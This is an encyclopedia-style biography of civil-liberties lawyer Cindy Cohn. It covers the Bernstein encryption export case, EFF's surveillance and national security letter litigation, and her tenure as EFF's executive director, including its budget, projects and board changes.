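# Cindy Cohn: lawyer and former executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation

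## How did Cindy Cohn become an internet lawyer, and what did the Bernstein case decide?

Cindy Cohn is an American civil-liberties lawyer who led the 1990s court challenge to US export controls on encryption, the scrambling of information so that only someone with the right key can read it. She was legal director and general counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) from 2000 to 2015, and its executive director from 2015 until June 2026.

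EFF is a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology through lawsuits, advocacy and software. Mitch Kapor, John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow launched it on 10 July 1990, according to Iain Thomson in *Exclusive interview with Cindy Cohn*. Kapor had started the software company Lotus, Gilmore was the fifth employee of Sun Microsystems, and Barlow was a lyricist for the Grateful Dead.

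### From Iowa to San Mateo

Cohn grew up Jewish in a small, mostly Christian Iowa town, and traces her choice of profession partly to a dispute over a high-school choir. She tells the story in her 2026 memoir, *Privacy's Defender*, and in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2026), *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism*. The choir had to perform religious music in a local church on Easter Sunday. Cohn felt like a fraud in rehearsal and asked to skip the concert, but the director said this would lower her grade. A friend's father, who was a lawyer, intervened, and she was allowed to miss the concert without losing marks, though she is not sure how he managed it. The published transcript of the interview has Cohn saying of her family that "we were Christian", but this is a transcription error. Hendrix's own question mentions a Jewish family in a mostly Christian town,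 and G.S. Hans, reviewing the memoir in Alta Journal, describes Cohn as one of the only Jewish people there.

Cohn majored in English, studying at the University of Iowa and the London School of Economics, and then took a law degree at the University of Michigan, whose law school alumni magazine lists her in the class of 1989. She held a fellowship at the United Nations Centre for Human Rights in Geneva before moving to San Francisco. In 1990 she threw a housewarming party, and Gilmore came with a group of hackers, a word Cohn uses in its old sense of people who work at a problem until they solve it. They were already chatting at all hours with people around the world, while Cohn still counted the minutes on long-distance calls. She started dating one of them and became friends with Gilmore. A few years later, when she was a junior lawyer at McGlashan & Sarrail, a small firm in San Mateo,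 Gilmore called her with a case.

### The student, the code and the licence

The case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. As Cohn retells the call, Gilmore said that a student wanted to publish some computer code on the internet and would go to jail as an arms dealer if he did. She asked whether the code blew things up, and Gilmore said no, it kept things secret. Cohn thought this sounded like a free speech problem under the First Amendment, and she talked her firm into letting her take the case without a fee.

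Accounts differ on when this happened. EFF (2026), in its biography of Cohn, dates her first involvement to 1993. In a book talk for the Internet Archive, Cohn placed the call in 1994, although the host had introduced her with the earlier date. She also recalled having spent only about a year in private practice by then, which is hard to reconcile with a party in San Francisco in 1990, so her recollection of dates from this period calls for some caution. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* shows that Bernstein's lawyers filed the complaint on 21 February 1995, which is consistent with either year for the call.

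Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle, which Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) describes in the appeals-court opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed and usually smaller size, and with a one-way hash function nobody can work back from the output to the input. The export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could easily build an encryption system around a publicly available hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to demonstrate this. Its source code (the program in the form that people write and read) filled fewer than four printed pages. He left out the hash function, so the code he submitted to the government could not encrypt anything as it stood. He also wrote a paper setting out the mathematics and, later, a set of instructions that restated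 the code in English.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and that he needed a licence to "export" the code, the instructions and even the paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued. The munitions list also covered tanks and surface-to-air missiles, and the government included encryption software for intelligence reasons. William Lowell, a State Department official, told the court that armies had always used encryption to hide their communications, and that foreign use of good encryption products would cut the United States off from information it needed about foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers. Officials therefore classified a program by what it could do, regardless of why its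 author wanted to publish it.

Bernstein faced a real risk of prison. Philip Zimmermann gave the court a declaration about the criminal investigation that followed when he published encryption software on the internet. According to Cohn, the licence requirement was a real barrier because the government was not granting licences to people like Bernstein.

### The argument

Cohn worked with Lee Tien, a lawyer in Berkeley, and with attorneys from the First Amendment Project, a free-speech group. They had to persuade a judge that source code is a form of expression. If it is, requiring a programmer to get a licence before posting code is like requiring an author to show a manuscript to a censor. That is a prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before publication, and American courts rarely allow it. Under Supreme Court precedent, a licensing scheme for speech must limit the official's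 discretion to refuse, set a short, fixed deadline for the decision, and give rejected applicants quick access to a judge. The last two conditions come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, which also made the censor responsible for going to court.

To support the argument that code is expression, Cohn's side filed fifteen declarations on 26 July 1996, including statements from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman and the physicist Paul Ginsparg. The most useful came from Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT. Abelson pointed out that the definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one, but an ancient procedure does: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat until the answer is good enough. Abelson then wrote the procedure in the programming language Lisp, and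 the code expressed the same knowledge more exactly than the prose.

Cohn has described her side as a "ragtag team". According to Hans in Alta Journal, Department of Justice lawyers gave her what the memoir calls the "let me tell you about your case, little girl" treatment.

### The district court, 1996 and 1997

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the case from beginning to end and ruled for Bernstein three times. On 15 April 1996 she denied the government's motion to dismiss and held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse treats this as the first such ruling. On 9 December 1996 she held that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint because their licensing scheme lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

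By then President Clinton had moved control over non-military encryption from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, which issued new licensing regulations, and Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge those too. Patel ruled on them on 25 August 1997 and found the same fault, calling their procedural protections "woefully inadequate". She ordered the government not to enforce the regulations against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. On 9 September she suspended the order to let the government appeal.

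### The Ninth Circuit panel, 6 May 1999

Cohn argued the appeal in San Francisco on 8 December 1997. Seventeen months later, a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld Patel's judgment two to one.

Fletcher, writing for the majority, first described the Commerce rules. Putting source code on a website that people abroad could reach counted as exporting it, unless the author took adequate precautions to keep them out. The same code printed on paper needed no licence, though officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could scan easily. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the regulations gave them no more specific guidance. They had ninety days to decide or refer the application to the President,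 and after a referral no deadline applied. An internal appeal had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome.

The licensing rules clearly failed the Supreme Court's conditions. The harder question was whether source code counted as expression. Fletcher concluded that it did, because cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. It made no difference that Bernstein could have put his idea in English. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without graphs, she observed, but that did not justify government review of economics papers that contain them.

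The government's best reply was that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can direct a machine without conveying anything to a person, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes, and that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. She also thought the government's argument would justify too much regulation, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and nobody would accept that the government could then license speech because it had become functional.

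Cohn remembers her opponents tossing around the words "national security" a lot, but they never made the one national-security argument that might have justified a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may block a publication that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. Fletcher noted that the Department of Justice did not claim that Snuffle came close to meeting that standard.

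Judge Thomas Nelson dissented on narrow grounds. He agreed that Bernstein used source code to express scientific ideas but thought most people did not. For nearly everyone who exports or receives encryption source code, Nelson wrote, it is a tool for building a machine that keeps messages secret, and exporting a tool is conduct. The distinction mattered because Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the regulations as a whole on behalf of everyone they affect. Courts allow such a challenge only when a law is aimed at expression or at conduct commonly associated with expression. Nelson concluded that the Commerce rules were not designed to silence scientists, because they also covered encryption hardware and did not restrict printed articles. He would have lifted the injunction and sent the case back so Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied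 to him, a claim Nelson thought might well succeed.

All three judges accepted that source code can be expressive, but they disagreed about how often it is. The 1996 declarations helped Bernstein on that point. The majority replied to Nelson that Bernstein had submitted extensive expert evidence that programmers frequently use source code to communicate, and that the government had submitted nothing to rebut it. That was a good answer in this case, but it is weaker support for a general claim about software, since a better-prepared opponent might have offered contrary evidence. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote made the majority, joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged that Nelson's view about function had force, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

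Fletcher emphasized that the panel's ruling was narrow. The panel did not hold that all software is expressive ("Much of it surely is not"), and it expressed no opinion on object code. In remarks that privacy advocates would value, she added that strong encryption might let people reclaim some of the privacy they had lost to electronic communication, and that government efforts to restrict it might therefore involve the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, as well as the First. She expressly left those questions undecided.

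### Withdrawal, new rules and a quiet end

Within days of the decision, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) carried a lawyer's warning that it would force a rethink in Washington if it remained the law, "a huge 'if'". The government asked for a rehearing en banc, before a larger group of the same court's judges. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed and withdrew the panel's opinion.

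The larger bench never heard the case. In January 2000 the Department of Commerce issued a rule that let it exempt publicly available encryption source code from the licence requirement, and on 11 April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein filed an amended complaint in January 2002, arguing that even the relaxed regulations amounted to a prior restraint, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Patel had sided with him in every important earlier ruling, but on 8 July 2003 she gave judgment to the government. She held that he lacked standing, meaning the actual or threatened injury that entitles a person to sue.

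### What survived as law

EFF gives a simpler account. *Privacy's Defenders Podcast* (Richman, 2026), written on EFF's behalf, says the ruling "held that code is speech" and set a precedent on which today's internet rests. The biography of Cohn calls the challenge successful, although the last judgment in the case went against Bernstein. Lawyers normally use "precedent" to mean a decision that later courts have to follow, and *Bernstein* set almost no precedent in that sense. The panel's opinion has bound no court since it was withdrawn. Patel's 1996 and 1997 rulings are still in the law reports, and other judges may find them persuasive, but no judge has to follow a district court.

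The binding precedent comes from an Ohio case, *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University and one of the fifteen people who gave declarations for Bernstein, ran into the same licensing rules when he wanted to teach a course on computers and the law. A district judge rejected his claims in 1998, in an opinion that Nelson quoted at length in his *Bernstein* dissent. On 4 April 2000, one week before *Bernstein* left the Ninth Circuit, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that judge and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The court never withdrew that opinion, which binds the federal courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But it did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new regulations, and accepted that a court may weigh what code does and that national security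 can sometimes outweigh the interest in publishing it.

*Bernstein* produced the first ruling that source code is speech, and an appeals court in another region later made the same principle law there. Cohn's case alone did not establish that principle, and neither court's decision covered all code.

### Who changed the policy?

The export rules did change, and when Thomson asked Cohn for the biggest win of her years at EFF, she named encryption. It is harder to say how much the lawsuit contributed to the change, because many richer and better-connected people wanted it too. The National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition of Silicon Valley software firms were among the groups that filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit, and the encryption company RSA Data Security joined another brief. American companies wanted to sell secure products abroad, and bills to loosen the controls had been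 before Congress since the mid-1990s.

The content and timing of the January 2000 exemption are the best evidence of the lawsuit's influence. The exemption covered publicly available source code, which is what Bernstein had wanted to post, and the government issued it after one panel had struck down the rules and before a larger one could rule on them. If the government had cared only about its exporters' sales, it would have had less reason to exempt code that people give away.

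Industry lobbying and a political decision in Washington probably did more than Cohn's court victories to secure the right to sell working encrypted products overseas. Hans, in Alta Journal, credits the case with helping online banking and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, but people use those as object code, on which Fletcher had declined to rule. She assumed that the Department of Commerce would have gone on controlling the export of object code and encryption devices even without power over source code. Her panel left Patel's wider order in place only because it could not rewrite the regulations line by line.

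## What did Cohn win and lose as EFF's legal director?

Cohn joined EFF's staff in 2000 as legal director and general counsel, the lawyer who handles an organisation's own legal affairs. As legal director, she supervised EFF's lawyers and its impact litigation, lawsuits taken on because a ruling would change the law for many people besides the client. The big cases could last more than a decade, so EFF also took quick ones. In Privacy Guides' *Interview with EFF Executive Director Cindy Cohn*, she describes its "John Doe" cases, in which a company that disliked an anonymous website tried to find out who ran it. EFF asked the judge to protect the name until the company produced some evidence of wrongdoing. These disputes usually ended within sixty days, and EFF won most of them.

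Her two long campaigns went less well in court. She challenged surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and the FBI's secret demands for customer records.

### Mark Klein's folder

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, EFF heard rumours that the NSA was monitoring Americans without warrants, but it had no evidence to take to court. In December 2005 the New York Times reported that the monitoring was real. Cohn and her colleagues began preparing a suit against the telephone companies, because they thought it would be easier than suing the government. In January 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came to EFF unannounced with what Richman describes as a manila folder of documents. Shari Steele, then the executive director, answered the door, and Klein asked her whether "you people" cared about privacy.

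The folder held wiring diagrams for AT&T's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. They showed that the company had fitted splitters to fibre-optic cables carrying internet traffic. A splitter divides the light into two beams, each carrying the whole signal. One beam continued to its destination, while the other went to Room 641A, a locked room that, according to Klein, only a technician with NSA clearance could enter. The diagrams were good evidence that AT&T was copying traffic in bulk, but they could not show what happened to the copy inside the room, which later hurt EFF badly.

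### Hepting v. AT&T

EFF sued AT&T at the end of January 2006 on behalf of its customers. The published decision, *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2006), lists Cohn first among the plaintiffs' lawyers, who included EFF colleagues and lawyers from several private firms. In April the plaintiffs asked the court to stop the surveillance and filed three of Klein's documents under seal. AT&T replied that the customers lacked standing, the personal injury that a lawsuit requires. In May the government joined the case and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence when disclosure would endanger national security.

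Judge Vaughn Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the history of the state secrets privilege in *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation*, his ruling of 20 July 2006. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 case in which three widows wanted the Air Force's report on the bomber crash that killed their husbands. The Supreme Court required the head of the department to consider the matter personally and formally claim the privilege. A judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. If there is, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it.

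In an older NSA case, Vietnam War protesters sued over the interception of their messages. An appeals court held in 1978 that the government did not have to confirm whether it had intercepted any of them. The court reasoned that a skilled analyst could assemble harmless-looking facts into a picture of how the NSA worked. In 1982 the same court held that protesters who could not prove interception had no standing to pursue their remaining claims.

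Walker still let *Hepting* go ahead. The government had already admitted to monitoring some calls without warrants, and AT&T had said publicly that it helped the government when the law allowed, so he did not think the subject of the case was still a secret. He refused to let EFF question AT&T yet about the alleged handover of calling records, which the government had not confirmed. Aftergood (2006), in *Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case*, called the decision a "rare judicial denial" of such a claim.

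Walker also allowed an immediate appeal, but Congress acted before the Ninth Circuit ruled. The FISA Amendments Act, which President George W. Bush signed in July 2008, gave the companies retroactive immunity. A judge now had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had not helped, or that it had helped with a presidential programme after receiving written assurance that the programme was lawful. Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and might refuse to help next time if they were held liable. Walker dismissed *Hepting* in 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012. Cohn's best ruling in the case probably helped bring about the law that ended it, because Congress would have had little reason to grant immunity if Walker had dismissed the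 suits in 2006.

### Jewel v. NSA

The immunity covered companies but not the government, and in September 2008 EFF sued the NSA. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022) describes five Californian customers of AT&T or Verizon who challenged three kinds of collection. In "upstream" collection, the NSA takes the content of messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. The other two were the bulk collection of telephone and internet metadata, which are records of who contacted whom and when, without the content.

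Cohn has explained that metadata mattered so much because the NSA used it for what it called contact chaining. The agency started with a suspect, then moved out to everyone in touch with the suspect, then to those people's contacts, and then one step further. She told Hendrix that if a terrorist ordered a pizza, everyone else who called the pizza parlour could end up under scrutiny.

Walker dismissed *Jewel* in 2010 because he thought the alleged harm was too widely shared for any individual to sue over. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it in December 2011 but warned that the plaintiffs might still struggle to prove standing. EFF won an important ruling in 2013, when Judge Jeffrey White, who had taken over the case, held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) displaced the state secrets privilege. FISA lets a judge examine secret evidence in private when an "aggrieved person" challenges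 surveillance. In 2017 White ordered the government to give him its classified evidence on whether the plaintiffs had standing.

The procedure was nearly useless to the plaintiffs. FISA defines an aggrieved person as someone the government has surveilled, so White decided in April 2019 that they first had to prove they had been surveilled, without using the secret evidence. He then found their public evidence inadequate. Klein had no independent knowledge of what the equipment in the room did and could "only speculate." EFF also offered an NSA inspector general's draft report that Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked thousands of the agency's files in 2013, swore was genuine. White held that Snowden could not authenticate it. The judge added that he would have dismissed the case even if the plaintiffs had standing, because the government could not defend itself without revealing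 secrets.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed in a four-page decision, *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2021). The judges agreed that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government interfered with their own communications, even counting the evidence that White had excluded. They did not reach the state secrets question, and they marked the decision as non-precedential. In March 2022, the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* that FISA does not displace the state secrets privilege, which defeated EFF's main argument. The Court refused to hear *Jewel* on 13 June 2022.

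The government had a stronger case for secrecy than EFF's supporters sometimes allow. Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, told the court that details about targets and cooperating companies would show adversaries which channels were safe. If judges told innocent people that the NSA had not spied on them, a real target could sue and infer something from a different answer. But by the same reasoning, an ordinary customer can almost never get a ruling on a secret programme unless the government discloses enough to make one possible. Criminal defendants have had more success getting a hearing, because prosecutors must notify them before using evidence from FISA surveillance. The Ninth Circuit upheld one such use in 2016, in *United States v. Mohamud*. *Jewel* ended after fourteen years without a decision on whether the programmes as a whole were lawful.

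### Which surveillance stopped, and why

According to her interviewer at Privacy Guides, Cohn writes in her memoir that EFF was instrumental in ending at least one mass surveillance programme and drastically scaling back another. She was more modest with Hendrix, saying that the programmes "needed to be stopped cold" but that "we chipped away" instead.

Both metadata programmes ended, as the Department of Justice confirmed in its brief, but neither ended because a judge ruled for EFF. The NSA closed the internet programme in 2011, and officials later gave operational and resource reasons. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had also been privately questioning its value. *Jewel* was on appeal at the time, and no public evidence links the suit to the closure.

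A leak, a lawsuit and an act of Congress ended the telephone programme. In June 2013 Snowden revealed a secret court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of that company, so it could show the injury that EFF's clients never managed to prove. It won in May 2015, when the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the law did not authorise the collection. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and bulk collection of phone records stopped that November. EFF had filed its own challenge in 2013, for a Los Angeles church and other groups. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Joint Case Status Conference Statement* records that this case was on hold from 2019 while *Jewel* continued.

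The NSA continued upstream collection but narrowed it in April 2017 to messages sent to or from a target, no longer collecting those that only mentioned one. It made the change after admitting to the surveillance court that its analysts had broken the rules for searching Americans' data.

EFF's lawsuits made Klein's evidence public seven years before Snowden's leaks, which must have helped the political campaign for reform. "Chipped away" describes this history better than "instrumental", at least for the litigation.

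### Section 702 after June 2026

The 2008 act that ended *Hepting* also created Section 702 of FISA, the legal basis for upstream collection. Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. Officials write general procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews them and can approve collection for up to a year. The government also collects messages that Americans send to targets, and EFF has long argued that the FBI should need a warrant to read them.

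Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and EFF celebrated that month in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). The surveillance continued, however, because the 2008 act's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026), and the FISA court had reportedly approved a new year of collection in March. Companies must still comply with the current orders, which run until 17 March 2027 according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

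The government considers this a serious loss and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). On 18 November it was still unclear whether Congress would attach an extension to the annual defence bill. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

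### National security letters

A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records. The bureau issues it without a judge's approval and usually orders the recipient never to disclose it. The FBI once used these letters sparingly, to track spies, but the Patriot Act of 2001 made them much easier to issue.

EFF's first chance to challenge a national security letter came in November 2007, when the FBI sent one to the Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco. EFF and the ACLU filed a sealed lawsuit that December, and the FBI withdrew the letter in a settlement the following spring. No judge ruled on the law, so the victory protected only the Archive. Cohn gave a slightly shortened account in her Internet Archive book talk, recalling that the government backed down right away and "we didn't have to fight it in court".

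The second chance came in 2011, when CREDO Mobile, a small and politically progressive phone company, called Cohn about a letter it had received. She was driving to Sacramento to testify and pulled off the road to talk. The callers feared that even phoning a lawyer broke the gag order and could put them in jail. EFF went to court for CREDO, and the government responded by suing the company, accusing it of obstructing a national security investigation. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, brought a similar challenge with EFF's help. According to Richman, neither company knew that the other was an EFF client.

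On 14 March 2013 Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in San Francisco held that the gag provisions violated the First Amendment. A company that wanted to speak had to start the court case itself, and the judge then had to accept the FBI's word about the danger unless the FBI had acted in bad faith. Illston thought this left courts too little power to check the government. Her argument resembled Cohn's in *Bernstein* and relied on the same film-censorship precedent. Illston also barred the FBI from issuing further letters under that law, but suspended her order so the government could appeal.

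Congress changed the law while the appeal was pending. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, if a company tells the FBI that it objects to a gag order, the government must go to court within thirty days to keep the order in place. The act also removed the rule that made judges defer to the FBI's word, and it required the Attorney General to set up regular reviews of old gag orders. EFF can claim some of the credit, but the ACLU deserves at least as much, because the rule about going to court came from a 2008 ruling in one of its cases, *Doe v. Mukasey*.

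The improvements then weakened the case of EFF's clients. Illston upheld the amended law in 2016, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with her on 17 July 2017. The judges accepted that a gag order restricts speech because of its content, so they applied the strictest test. They held that the new law passed because it served a compelling interest in national security and gave recipients a way to get a judge's decision.

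Cohn said EFF could not tell the world that CREDO was its client for six years. She took the first call and oversaw the case as legal director, but colleagues did much of the courtroom work. Andrew Crocker, an EFF staff attorney, argued the 2017 appeal, when Cohn was already running the organisation.

### Bunner, Diebold and Sony BMG

*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* began in December 1999, shortly before Cohn joined EFF's staff. The association, which licensed the encryption on DVDs, sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked it. It accused one of them, Andrew Bunner, of spreading its trade secrets by posting code he had copied from another website. A judge ordered the defendants to take the code down, but a California appeals court reversed the order as a prior restraint. In August 2003 the state's Supreme Court agreed that the code was speech but held that a judge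 could still block its publication to protect a genuine trade secret. In February 2004 the appeals court ruled for Bunner because DeCSS had already spread so widely that the association had not shown there was a secret left to protect. Bunner won, but the state Supreme Court's rule protected speech less than EFF had wanted. Cohn was one of several lawyers on his side, and David Greene of the First Amendment Project argued the case in the state Supreme Court.

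Cohn worked on *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* with Wendy Seltzer and Opsahl. In 2003 two Swarthmore College students posted leaked emails in which employees of Diebold, a voting machine manufacturer, discussed flaws in its machines. Diebold sent copyright complaints to the companies and colleges that hosted or linked to the emails, and most removed them to avoid being sued. Online Policy Group, a nonprofit internet provider, refused. EFF represented the provider, and Jennifer Granick's clinic at Stanford Law School represented the students. In September 2004 Judge Jeremy Fogel held that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, because no reasonable copyright holder could have thought that copyright barred publishing emails about problems with voting machines. Diebold, the first company a court had held liable under the section of US copyright law that penalises false takedown demands,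 paid $125,000 in damages and legal fees.

The Sony BMG case was about software that the record company put on music CDs in 2005 to limit copying. One program, XCP, installed itself on customers' Windows computers and hid its files in a way that let other malicious programs hide too. The security researcher Mark Russinovich exposed it that October. EFF sued in November with two private firms, and Cohn was among the lawyers for the customers. Sony BMG had already announced a recall of the XCP discs because of public anger, not the lawsuit. The settlement, which a federal judge in New York approved in May 2006, added compensation for buyers of XCP discs, who could exchange them for clean copies and claim either $7.50 and a free album download or three free albums. It also covered MediaMax, a second copy-protection program with security flaws, and stopped Sony BMG from making more discs with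 either program.

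## How did Cohn run EFF, and how was a successor chosen?

On 5 November 2014 EFF announced that Cohn would take over from Shari Steele as executive director in April 2015. Steele had run the organisation for 14 years and was moving to the Seattle area with her family. Middlebury's *Cindy Cohn, Digital Rights Freedom Fighter, Named EFF Executive Director* (2014) described the appointment as part of "a major management overhaul". Corynne McSherry, who led EFF's intellectual property work, succeeded Cohn as legal director. Kurt Opsahl, the deputy general counsel, succeeded her as general counsel and also became deputy executive director, the main contact for the fundraising, finance and operations teams.

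### Growth

According to EFF, its yearly budget grew under Steele from less than $1 million in 1999 to almost $9 million, and its membership grew from fewer than 2,000 to more than 24,000. EFF kept growing under Cohn, but more slowly.

| | Start of Cohn's tenure | End of Cohn's tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 (November 2014) | 125 (September 2025) |
| Revenue, year to June | $17.1 million (2015) | $21.6 million (2025) |
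| Spending, year to June | $9.2 million (2015) | $25.8 million (2025) |
| Net assets at end of June | $29.8 million (2015) | $56.1 million (2025) |
| Dues-paying members | more than 25,000 (2015) | more than 30,000 (2026) |

The financial figures come from EFF's tax returns. ProPublica's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc* collects the older returns, and EFF (2026) published the latest, which Cohn signed off as executive director. Spending rose every year and is a better measure of growth than revenue, which a few large gifts can greatly increase in a single year. Revenue fell to $11.1 million in Cohn's first full year and reached $29.4 million in the year to June 2024, when EFF received $11.7 million in legacy gifts (money left in supporters' wills). In the year to June 2025, EFF spent $4.2 million more than it received, its largest deficit since at least 2011, although its net assets still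 equalled about two years of spending. Salaries and benefits made up nearly four-fifths of spending.

Cohn did not meet her own goal for EFF's membership. In her first letter to supporters as director, published in *EFFector*, she wrote that she would like to see it double from just over 25,000. EFF's *Annual Report 2016* already gave the figure as more than 30,000, and Cohn used the same figure when she left ten years later. The rounding may hide some growth, but EFF would very likely have reported reaching 50,000 members.

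### Encrypting the web

Before Cohn took charge, EFF's technologists had started their most widely used project, which concerned HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate from a certificate authority, which checks who controls the site. Most authorities charged money and made the process difficult, so many small sites didn't offer HTTPS.

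With Mozilla, the University of Michigan and other partners, EFF developed Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues certificates automatically and for free. It opened to the public in December 2015. According to EFF's *Annual Report 2015*, it had just issued its two-millionth certificate when the report was written. EFF also maintains Certbot, a free program that website owners use to get and renew certificates. At the end of 2024, 4.5 million installations of Certbot were maintaining certificates for 33 million domains, according to EFF's *Annual Report* for that year.

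Cohn can take credit for supporting this work through a decade of budgets. The idea and the engineering came from other people.

### Consumer privacy and competition

Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks hidden trackers, also predates Cohn's time as director. EFF released an early version in 2014 and had counted more than 500,000 downloads by its 2015 report. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* lists 4 million active users. The number of active users probably grew more than eightfold, since many people who download an extension later stop using it.

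EFF also gave this work more senior staff. Its tax return for the year to June 2019 is the first to list a director of consumer privacy engineering, Andres Arrieta, among its best-paid employees. EFF was now targeting companies as well as governments. It campaigned for almost five years against Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, and in 2024 Ring announced that it would close the tool police used to ask owners for footage. EFF called this a major victory.

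EFF's effect on competition is harder to determine. It built up a policy team for Europe and lobbied there for rules that would weaken the largest platforms' hold on the internet. In the United States, it supported the right to repair, which lets people fix their own devices or take them to an independent shop. Eight states had right-to-repair laws by the end of 2025, but EFF was one of many groups that wanted them.

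### Mapping police surveillance

Cohn's own priorities are clearest in EFF's work on local police. In her 2015 letter, she still put NSA surveillance first, but she announced that EFF was also turning to "the surveillance that happens in the streets", including facial recognition and licence plate readers. That year EFF launched Street Level Surveillance, a set of guides to the equipment police use.

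In 2020 EFF followed this with the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database where residents and reporters can look up which surveillance technologies police agencies use. EFF runs it with the journalism school at the University of Nevada, Reno, and more than 1,000 students and volunteers have gathered the entries from public sources. The Atlas had 11,700 entries in 2024 and more than 15,000 a year later.

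EFF's work on licence plate readers combined this research with lawsuits and local campaigns. The cameras record passing cars, and the combined records show where drivers have been. In her last annual review, published by EFF (2025), Cohn traced this work to a 2013 lawsuit for records of how police used the readers. EFF won that case in the California Supreme Court. In 2025 it obtained further records showing that officers had run racist searches. That November it helped sue San Jose for searching the data without warrants, and activists in Austin, Texas, persuaded their city to reject a new camera contract.

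Under Cohn, EFF also continued to sue the federal government. In February 2025 it sued over the Department of Government Efficiency's access to records at the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' files. The department was the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. In June a judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. In October EFF and several labour unions sued again, over the government's monitoring of what people say online.

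### The removal of John Gilmore

Gilmore had brought Cohn into the *Bernstein* case and, in the 2014 announcement, called her "a great strategist". In October 2021 EFF's board voted to remove him.

EFF said that in recent years it and Gilmore had "not seen eye-to-eye on how to best communicate and work together", and that they could not agree on a way for him to stay in a governance role. The board made him a board member emeritus, an honorary position he still held in 2026. In the same announcement, Gilmore said he was proud of EFF's impact and that his departure would "leave a strong board and an even stronger staff".

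Neither side said what they had disagreed about. FOSS Force, a news site about free and open-source software, later called it a "governance dispute" and described Gilmore as not afraid to stir things up. The decision was formally the board's, and there is no public evidence of what Cohn advised, but it must have been awkward for her. EFF acknowledged in its statement that it would not exist without Gilmore, who had given it a lot of money and recruited Steele, Cohn and Tien.

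### Who pays for EFF?

An EFF technologist tested Binge On, a T-Mobile service that the company said optimised video, and found that it only slowed video down. When EFF asked John Legere, then T-Mobile's chief executive, about it on Twitter in early 2016, he replied with an expletive and asked why EFF was stirring up trouble "and who pays you?"

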